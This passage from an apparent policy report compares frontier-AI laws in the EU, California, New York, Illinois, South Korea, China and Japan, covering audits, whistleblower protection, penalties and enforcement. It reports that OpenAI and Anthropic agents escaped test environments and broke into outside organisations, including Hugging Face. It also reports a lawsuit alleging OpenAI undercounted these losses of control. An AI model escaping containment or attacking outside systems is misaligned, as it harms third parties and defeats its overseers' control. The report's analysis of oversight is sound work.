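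Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Sources disagree on whether New York has a similar rule. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in New York or California law. The law firm appears to be right about the current law, since the amended RAISE Act requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

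In the hacking example, an Illinois auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests promised in its framework, applied its safety margin and reported the score accurately, but would not have to repeat the tests. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards", so a developer with a vague framework should find it easier to pass. Levi and colleagues do not mention a duty for auditors to identify unclear passages in the framework, a duty that California's deleted clause would have included.

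The audits may also come too late to affect a release. An auditor might not examine a model released in February until the following January, after customers have moved to a newer one.

### California's register of auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

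Neither SB 53 nor AB 1405 appears to require frontier developers to be audited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 that the bill would prepare for such auditing "should such auditing be required by law in the future". California will therefore regulate auditors even though SB 53 creates no work for them. Illinois will require audits a year before California has to set up its register of auditors.

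### Whistleblowers in California

Employees often know things that an evaluator would need months to discover. SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out what such a person may report:

- activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
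- violations of SB 53

The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Senator Wiener told the committee that the protections extend to smaller models (CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

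Suppose a company publishes a score of 39% for its model, but one of its safety testers knows the model scored 46%. She can report the false statement to the Attorney General as a violation of SB 53. An engineer on another team who saw the same result is not a covered employee under SB 53, but California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations of law to the government.

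Trade groups used that overlap to argue that SB 53 needed no special rules. In a letter quoted by the California Legislature, they also complained that "specific and substantial danger" is subjective and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. They are partly right about the overlap, because many safety complaints now concern violations of SB 53 itself. But the general law might not protect an employee who reported a danger that the developer's framework allowed.

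Illinois also protects covered employees who act as whistleblowers and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that these duties start on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits.

### Why California dropped contractors

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had two provisions, both missing from the final law, that would have protected far more people. The first defined employees to include contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members involved in managing catastrophic risk. The second banned contracts that stopped outside safety organisations and their staff from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation to the Attorney General.

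Lawmakers seem to have removed the protection for contractors in the last round of amendments, on 5 September, since Transformer still listed contractors as protected a few days earlier. The committee again gave no reason beyond the opposition's concerns. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

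The change leaves outside evaluators exposed to lawsuits. Suppose a contractor runs the hacking tests and gets 46%, but the developer then publishes 39%. If the contractor has signed a confidentiality agreement, the developer could sue it for reporting the discrepancy to the Attorney General, and SB 53 would provide no defence. Other laws might, but few contractors would want to risk a lawsuit without knowing.

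### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to the AI Office. The tool is open to people who work for a developer of general-purpose models or have another professional connection to one. They can remain anonymous, write in any official EU language, and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox.

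Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. It covers current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. The contractor in the example would therefore be much better protected in Dublin than in San Francisco.

The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so an employee in California can send the AI Office a report but may struggle to use European law against an American employer. The Code partly fills this gap by saying that companies with a healthy risk culture do not retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore ask a signatory about retaliation, but the employee still has no right to sue under the Code.

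### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute over the dismissals is partly about contact with METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly specify what information was involved.

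The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

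The letter also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. It urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both could be partly true, since Korbak's job may have included talking to METR while OpenAI's rules prohibited him from sharing certain facts. If the rules were as clear as OpenAI says, it could publish the relevant ones without revealing what the researchers disclosed.

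SB 53 would probably not have protected the contact with METR. The three may well have been covered employees, but METR is not a government authority or part of OpenAI, so telling it about a danger is not a protected disclosure. Neither side's account, as ABC News reports it, mentions a complaint to the authorities.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make outside investigations harder. An evaluator who relies on logs needs to know which ones to request, and often learns that from staff. Employees who are unsure what they may say will be tempted to say little. A developer and an evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, which staff may talk to the evaluator and which subjects are off limits.

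### Who would carry out the audits

People who commented on the draft report of California's expert working group said that outside evaluation was an immature field without standards or a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The privacy committee quoted these concerns in July 2025 but still added the audit clause.

The shortage is mainly of expertise. Few companies are likely to qualify as large frontier developers, so Illinois may need no more than ten audits a year. But each audit requires people who understand both corporate compliance and the testing of frontier models. Many people who understand that testing work for the developers or used to, which creates conflicts of interest.

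The small number of clients also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. If three audit firms split nine developers evenly, each developer would provide about a third of a firm's income from this work. In Illinois the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wrote a harsh report could lose that income the following year.

The Illinois Act already lets the emergency management agency charge large developers fees to cover the costs of administering the law. Lawmakers could extend that arrangement so that the agency, rather than the developer, chose the auditor and billed the developer for the audit. Developers could then no longer replace an auditor for being too strict, though some conflicts of interest would remain.

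AI auditors have to work largely from a framework that the client wrote, whereas accountants have detailed common rules for recording a sale or valuing a debt. Supporters often compare the two, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will "act like financial accounting firms". The Illinois Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no settled safety standards to audit against, so the first few audits may set them.

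Giving outside evaluators a copy of a model also creates a security risk. Criminals would want to steal a model that will help with any cyberattack, and every outside organisation with a copy is another target. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own computers, but the developer may then be able to watch their tests and control the logs. Evaluators may also have to keep the evidence for their conclusions secret, which limits what the public learns.

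### Are mandatory audits premature?

The working group argued for outside assessment because developers alone cannot fully understand their models' risks, and because outsiders are more numerous, more varied in background and independent. It also expected companies to compete on safety once outsiders could verify their claims. The privacy committee compared unaudited developers to students who grade their own exams. It added that governments can help create a market for auditors when companies have too little reason to do so.

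The industry's main objection is timing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditor laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI, however, supported both laws. Audits could also give customers and officials false assurance if an auditor without the right skills approves a developer's report.

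These objections are much stronger for some questions than for others. With access and a few competent engineers, auditors can check whether the 39% figure matches the logs, whether the developer left out a worse result, and whether the tested version is the one on sale, all without new science. For these tasks, Illinois's 2028 start date looks cautious, and California's 2030 date looked very cautious.

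It is much harder to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release than to check whether its developer complied with the rules, and no one currently knows enough to certify a model as safe. Lawmakers can instead limit audits to compliance, as Illinois does, and have outside evaluators look for abilities the developer missed. But none of the three state laws gives those evaluators a right to test the model.

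## Regulators' powers, penalties and first cases

The European Commission has a legal right to test a developer's model, which outside evaluators in the three states lack. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December the Commission had used only the mildest, the request for information. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, but under general business and nuisance law rather than SB 53.

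### From a request to a fine

The AI Act gives its enforcement powers to the Commission, and the AI Office carries out most of the enforcement. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as steps of increasing severity.

| Step | When the Commission may take it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Whenever it needs to assess compliance | Documentation and any other necessary information |
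| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel | Access to the model |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | They are "necessary and appropriate" | Steps to comply, or to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation found |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | They are "necessary and appropriate" | Limits on the model's availability, or its removal from the market |
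| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules, gave false information, refused access or ignored a demanded measure, deliberately or through negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can skip steps. It can fine a developer for breaking the Act without first testing the model, for example.

The European Commission can ask a developer questions under Article 91 without suspecting a breach. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for the answers.

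For evaluations under Article 92, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets officials demand a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host it, and a way to inspect and change its state while it runs. Officials can ask for more access than the developer's own staff have. If necessary, they can also make the developer switch off any logging of their actions, so that it cannot watch the tests.

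Article 93 lets the Commission demand steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55, which covers systemic risk. To make a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". This condition suits a model that will explain how to build a weapon better than it suits the Hugging Face attack, where much of the problem lay in OpenAI's test environment. The power to restrict or recall a model has no such condition, so on a plain reading the Commission could demand a recall more easily than a safer test environment.

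In urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to health, the Commission can order interim measures on initial evidence of a breach, including orders to keep a model off the market. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release. A developer would probably challenge such an order in court, because the power comes from the implementing act and Article 93 does not list it.

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it ends. Each new request for information restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years.

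Many cases may end without a fine. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office about possible measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. The Commission can reopen a case if the developer has broken its promise or supplied misleading information.

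### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described two strands.

One set of questions, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The office asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not name the companies. She said the office had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

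The other strand was about copyright. The office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who put the total for both strands at "more than 30", with companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Both figures can be right if most developers in the safety strand also received the copyright questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the systemic-risk questions as additional, which supports this explanation.

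A developer that does not answer the first request gets a second, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores that one too. The requests are a mild step, but they may have had some effect. The number of training-data summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December, though some developers would have published theirs anyway and others were releasing new models.

### Possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic

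In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests. It asked for more detail and whether the models had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened proceedings.

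Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. To win on that basis, the Commission would have to overcome the argument that the Act exempts testing before release.

Timing may also be a problem, because the attacks took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine. The developers' duties had applied for a year by then, but EU law does not normally allow a penalty that was unavailable at the time of the offence. The Commission could avoid this by pursuing a breach that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the developer had not corrected or a serious incident it had not reported.

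Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests how long a case could take. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening that case.

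### What California and New York can do

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and must sue to collect a penalty. The law gives neither the Attorney General nor the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, the right to test models or broad power to make rules.

New York gives more of the work to a single office. The new office, in the Department of Financial Services, will receive incident reports, monitor compliance and make rules "as needed", according to DWT. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it already knows how to examine a company's controls, but it has less experience judging whether an AI model can hack.

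The office could use its rule-making power to settle questions that the RAISE Act leaves open, such as what counts as describing safeguards "in detail" or using a model "extensively" inside the company. It could not remove the requirement of death or injury from the definition of a reportable incident, because the legislature wrote that requirement into the Act. But it might be able to get much of the same information by creating a separate duty to report near misses.

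Large developers will fund the office by each paying a share of its operating costs. They must also renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if their ownership or other important details change. The department can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct a false one. It will publish a list of the developers that have filed. California has no such list, so the public there has to guess which companies the state considers large frontier developers.

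### The penalties compared

Suppose a company has $40 billion in yearly turnover. The table shows the most it could owe under each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time the company needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| California SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
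| New York RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |

California would need to prove 1,200 violations to reach the EU's maximum fine, and New York would need to prove about 400. Neither is realistic, because a developer publishes only one framework and a few reports a year.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the EU's maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. Christoph also mentions a lower cap of 1% for developers that withhold information or refuse access to a model, which seems to be a mistake. Article 101 sets the same 3% cap for those offences, and the 1% cap comes from Article 99 and applies to companies that mislead national authorities.

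Removal from the market could cost the company more than a fine. If it earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, losing those sales for just over six weeks would cost it $1.2 billion. A developer with one flagship model might therefore fear removal under Article 93 more than a fine under Article 101.

The state fines alone are too small to change a large developer's decisions. If delaying a release for a week to finish testing would cost a company $100 million in sales, a $1 million fine gives it no financial reason to wait. A public finding that the company had lied about safety could drive customers away, and the company could use a similar finding against a competitor. This risk to reputation may deter some companies, but it is a strange basis for a law about catastrophes.

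### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint makes two main accusations.

The first accusation is that OpenAI misled the public. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured people that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring. But the complaint alleges that for weeks it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. This accusation depends on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

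The second accusation is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights that a whole community shares. California's nuisance provisions date from 1872, and cities and states have long used such laws against polluters. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

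Bonta is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop these practices and remove the danger. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

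The complaint describes that engagement very differently. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint says the company responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The deception claim looks stronger. A company will struggle to defend a promise of robust monitoring if it learned from its victim that it had lost control of hundreds of agents. The difference between 80 incidents and 27 is weaker evidence, because some of the unlisted incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI would have misled people only if it had implied that its list was complete. Pusateri's point about other labs is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements were true.

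The nuisance claim is more ambitious because OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations, not the public at large. But California's courts have interpreted nuisance broadly before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous when it tested them.

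### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provisions but not SB 53, and none of the remedies that Xinhua lists comes from SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of it could count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies also resembles a breach of SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its own framework.

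Bonta might have preferred the older laws for good reasons. Claiming that OpenAI should have reported the attack would have contradicted the state's own emergency office, which had testified that OpenAI did not have to. Claiming that OpenAI broke its framework would have led to a long argument about phrases such as "where appropriate". SB 53 also bans false statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its framework, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive statements about any kind of testing.

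The remedies in this case are also better than SB 53's fine, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

The penalties could also be greater, even at a maximum of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each Californian who saw a misleading promise, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion for one million readers. A judge can set a much lower amount per violation and surely would here. Still, in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, which the trial judge had calculated by counting individual misleading marketing communications.

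In its biggest AI safety case so far, California is relying on older laws, even though lawmakers passed SB 53 specifically with frontier developers in mind. SB 53 is still useful because it forces large developers to make statements that the Attorney General can later compare with their conduct. A law against deception applies only when a company says something, so without a duty to publish, a developer could avoid most deception claims by saying very little about safety.

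General law has its own weaknesses. A developer cannot look up how secure a test environment must be to avoid legally counting as a nuisance, and a judge with no background in AI may have to decide. The case could take years, while models change every few months. There is also no case unless one elected official chooses to sue.

The trouble over the subpoena shows another advantage of the European system. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 3% of turnover for an incomplete answer, whereas Bonta has to go to court to force a better one.

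### Staff and expertise

The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models with a team of 36, as Stan reported when the powers took effect. That is about one person for each company that received a request in August. The team has to read answers from companies with thousands of engineers, compare them with long safety reports, and decide whether the companies have left anything out.

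The AI Office's workload is also growing because the Digital Omnibus made it responsible for AI systems, such as chatbots, that developers build on their own models, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. According to the European Commission, the office now enforces the Act's bans and its new rules on labelling deepfakes for those systems too. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

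Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and hire others to evaluate models. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the implementing act could narrow the choice further. Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission must consider any contracts the evaluator had with the developer or one of its competitors in at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible rule against conflicts of interest, but it may count against the most experienced groups, because they usually get their experience by working with developers.

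Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, has criticised the office as too passive. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), he complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a "corporate blog post" and called on the office to use its powers more actively. He may have been wrong about the blog post, since OpenAI reportedly told the Commission first. His criticism that the office is too passive has more support, because it learned of the attack only after the victim had discovered it.

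The way New York funds its office could help with staffing, since the budget can grow without taking money from schools or roads. It does not solve the shortage of experts, because developers can pay them far more.

### Political pressure and the federal effort to displace state laws

Most of the companies the AI Office supervises most closely are American, so a large fine could cause a trade dispute. After the EU fined X in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, France's leading AI developer, as a possible target. Such threats give the Commission a reason to prefer negotiated commitments to fines and to choose a first case it is confident of winning, though nobody can show that they have slowed the AI Office.

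In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order favouring a "minimally burdensome national standard" over state AI laws. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband funding.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. In court, it could argue that a law burdens trade between states or violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. xAI made the free-speech argument against California's training-data law and failed to get that law suspended. The administration also wants Congress to pass a statute that overrides state AI laws. The national policy framework it published in 2026 specifically mentions state laws that regulate "AI development", a description that fits SB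 53 and the RAISE Act well.

California and New York use nearly identical definitions and require nearly identical documents, which weakens the main argument for a single national law, that developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The two states' deadlines for reporting incidents still differ, but a company can comply with both by meeting the shorter one.

Both states also leave room for federal incident-reporting rules. New York's department may designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, as long as it sends the department copies of its reports, and breaking that standard counts as a violation of the RAISE Act. California has a similar provision. However, the administration's order aims for a lighter reporting system than the states'.

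Bonta's suit might survive a federal law that overrode SB 53. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provisions, which apply to every business, and Congress often leaves such laws in place when it overrides state rules for one industry. Much would depend on the federal law's wording. If it barred states from regulating AI development in any way, OpenAI could argue that this also rules out a court order on how it tests models.

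Without the state laws, developers that sell in Europe would still have to assess systemic risks and report to the AI Office, but Americans would lose their right to read the results.

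## Other countries and international reporting schemes

South Korea has the law closest to those of the EU, California and New York. China checks a generative AI service before the public can use it, while Japan and the United Kingdom rely mostly on cooperation. The G7 countries have a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers, but nobody verifies the answers.

### South Korea's duties for the largest models

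South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The safety duties in Article 32 start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same threshold as in California and New York. The developer of a system above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains that the Korean rule covers a system only if it meets the compute threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Because of the state-of-the-art test, developers can argue that a model no longer qualifies once newer ones overtake it. But the Korean rule is wider than the American ones in that it applies to AI systems in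 general, so it could cover a very large model built only to design proteins.

Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting an individual accident. It also does not require developers to publish anything, so the public may never learn what a developer told the ministry.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes South Korea's threshold for being ten times the EU's and predicts that very few models will ever meet it. That prediction now looks wrong, since Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. But Park found that no Korean model had reached it by early 2026, so the safety duties could then affect only foreign developers. He also found the ministry's safety guideline broad and ambiguous.

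A foreign company without an office in Korea may have to appoint a representative there. According to the US Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the requirement applies if the company meets any one of three thresholds: about $662 million in total yearly revenue, $6.6 million in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea.

### Notices, labels and fines in South Korea

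Article 31 has no compute threshold, so it applies to far more companies. A company that offers a product based on generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses it, and must label the output. A logo or a line of text is enough if the output stays inside a chatbot or game. If users can download or share the output, the company must add either a visible or audible label, or a machine-readable label plus at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic fake images, video and sound always need a label that people can notice.

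The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) notes in *Drawing Our Company's "AI Map"* that exceptions apply where the use of AI is already obvious or purely internal. The bigger gap is that the Act does not apply to ordinary users, who, according to Park, make most deepfakes. These users can also crop a visible label out of an image.

If a company buys AI software to screen job applicants, the ministry treats the company as the "user" whom the Act protects. The applicants get almost no protection under the Act, though the EU would protect them. A presidential council on AI strategy, which includes Park, has told the ministry to prepare an amendment that protects people affected by AI systems.

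The council also wants the ministry to explicitly exclude general-purpose models from the rules on "high-impact" AI, which cover uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. The current guidelines do not settle whether a model's developer has duties when a customer uses the model for one of these purposes.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company with $40 billion in yearly turnover takes in that much in 16 seconds. If a developer skipped its safety assessment, the ministry would first have to order it to comply, and could fine it only if it ignored the order. An order to suspend a service would hurt a large company much more than the fine.

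### South Korea's first year

The ministry has barely used these powers. It promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The first year therefore provides little evidence about whether the rules make models safer, although it provides a good deal about which rules confuse companies.

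By late September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries. Cho (2026), in *"Interpretation Gaps" Across the AI Basic Act*, reports that 212 were about notices and labels and 117 were about whether a product counted as high-impact. Companies complained that an invisible watermark is hardly worth using if they must add a notice anyway. One legal expert suggested putting the labelling duty on model developers, who can build the watermark into their models.

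Between 22 June and 3 August, legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels*. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would give officials a decision that Article 32 leaves largely to developers. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would split the labelling duty, with developers adding machine-readable labels and the companies that use their models adding visible ones.

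The ministry's own study group prefers to change less. The *Electronic Times*, a Korean newspaper, reported on 9 December 2026 that after about eight months of work the group had a draft that tidies up the Act's terms, keeps regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum and leaves agents under the existing law. The draft may not satisfy critics such as the lawyer Kang Ji-won, who argued in a November speech that the Act lacks procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm (reported in Kim, 2026, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?*).

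The grace period is due to end in January 2027. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it because officials have not settled the detailed standards. The government had said from the start that it might extend the period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The employers have a reasonable case on high-impact AI, since the ministry is still revising its guidelines and may not publish them until mid-2027, as Seoul Shinmun's *"No Room to Slow AI"* (2026) reported. Their case on Article 32 is much weaker, because the few developers it covers are large and most already do similar work for the EU.

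Korea's spending plans also suggest that safety is not the priority. According to the *Electronic Times*' *Safety Budget* report (2026), the science ministry's 2027 budget allocates over 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won to safety and trust, a 224-fold difference.

### China checks services before they open

China regulates particular uses of AI through separate measures, and Park thinks a single general AI law is unlikely. The most important one for general-purpose models is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers public chatbots. Officials can ask for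 changes or decline to accept the filing, so the procedure works much like a licence.

A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, sets out what the company has to test. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Its main tests have fixed pass marks:

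- **Training data:** the company samples each source before collecting from it, and may not use a source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.
- **Answers:** the company puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should.

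China sets the kind of limits that the EU, California and New York have avoided. A Chinese developer can do the testing itself and write many of the questions, but it cannot choose its own pass mark. The marks are not very strict, since a model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and pass. The tests mainly cover what a model says, so a model could pass all of them and still be able to break into a hospital's network.

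The 2024 document tells developers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or weapons, but it sets no pass mark. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, discusses these dangers at more length, including loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends safeguards. The framework is non-binding guidance. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but create no detailed testing duty for developers.

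The Chinese state learns much more than the public does. A company's filing describes its training data, safety measures and test results, and officials can demand further explanations of the data and algorithms. The regulator publishes little beyond the name of each approved service, the company behind it and a filing number. It had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. Some of the best public information about the training data of Chinese models may now be the summaries that ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have published because the EU requires them.

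Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to put visible or audible labels on much of their AI-generated content and add hidden labels to file metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn viewers about AI-generated content. Users who post such content must declare it, a requirement that covers part of what Korea's law leaves out.

The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer whose unreleased model escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did, would not have broken the filing rules. General cybersecurity law would still apply. It requires network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but that duty falls most clearly on the organisation whose network was attacked.

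### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly requires the government to support AI research and use. Companies that develop or use AI must try to cooperate with government policy. If AI infringes people's rights, officials can investigate and give guidance or advice. The Act sets no compute threshold, requires no documents and imposes no fines.

In an early example from January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the platform that offers xAI's chatbot Grok, to improve its safeguards after users made sexualised images of real people with Grok. X had commercial reasons to comply, but the Act gave the Cabinet Office no power to penalise it for refusing. Officials can publicise what they find, which may work quite well on Japanese companies that depend on government contracts and goodwill, but is likely to work less well on a foreign developer with few local customers.

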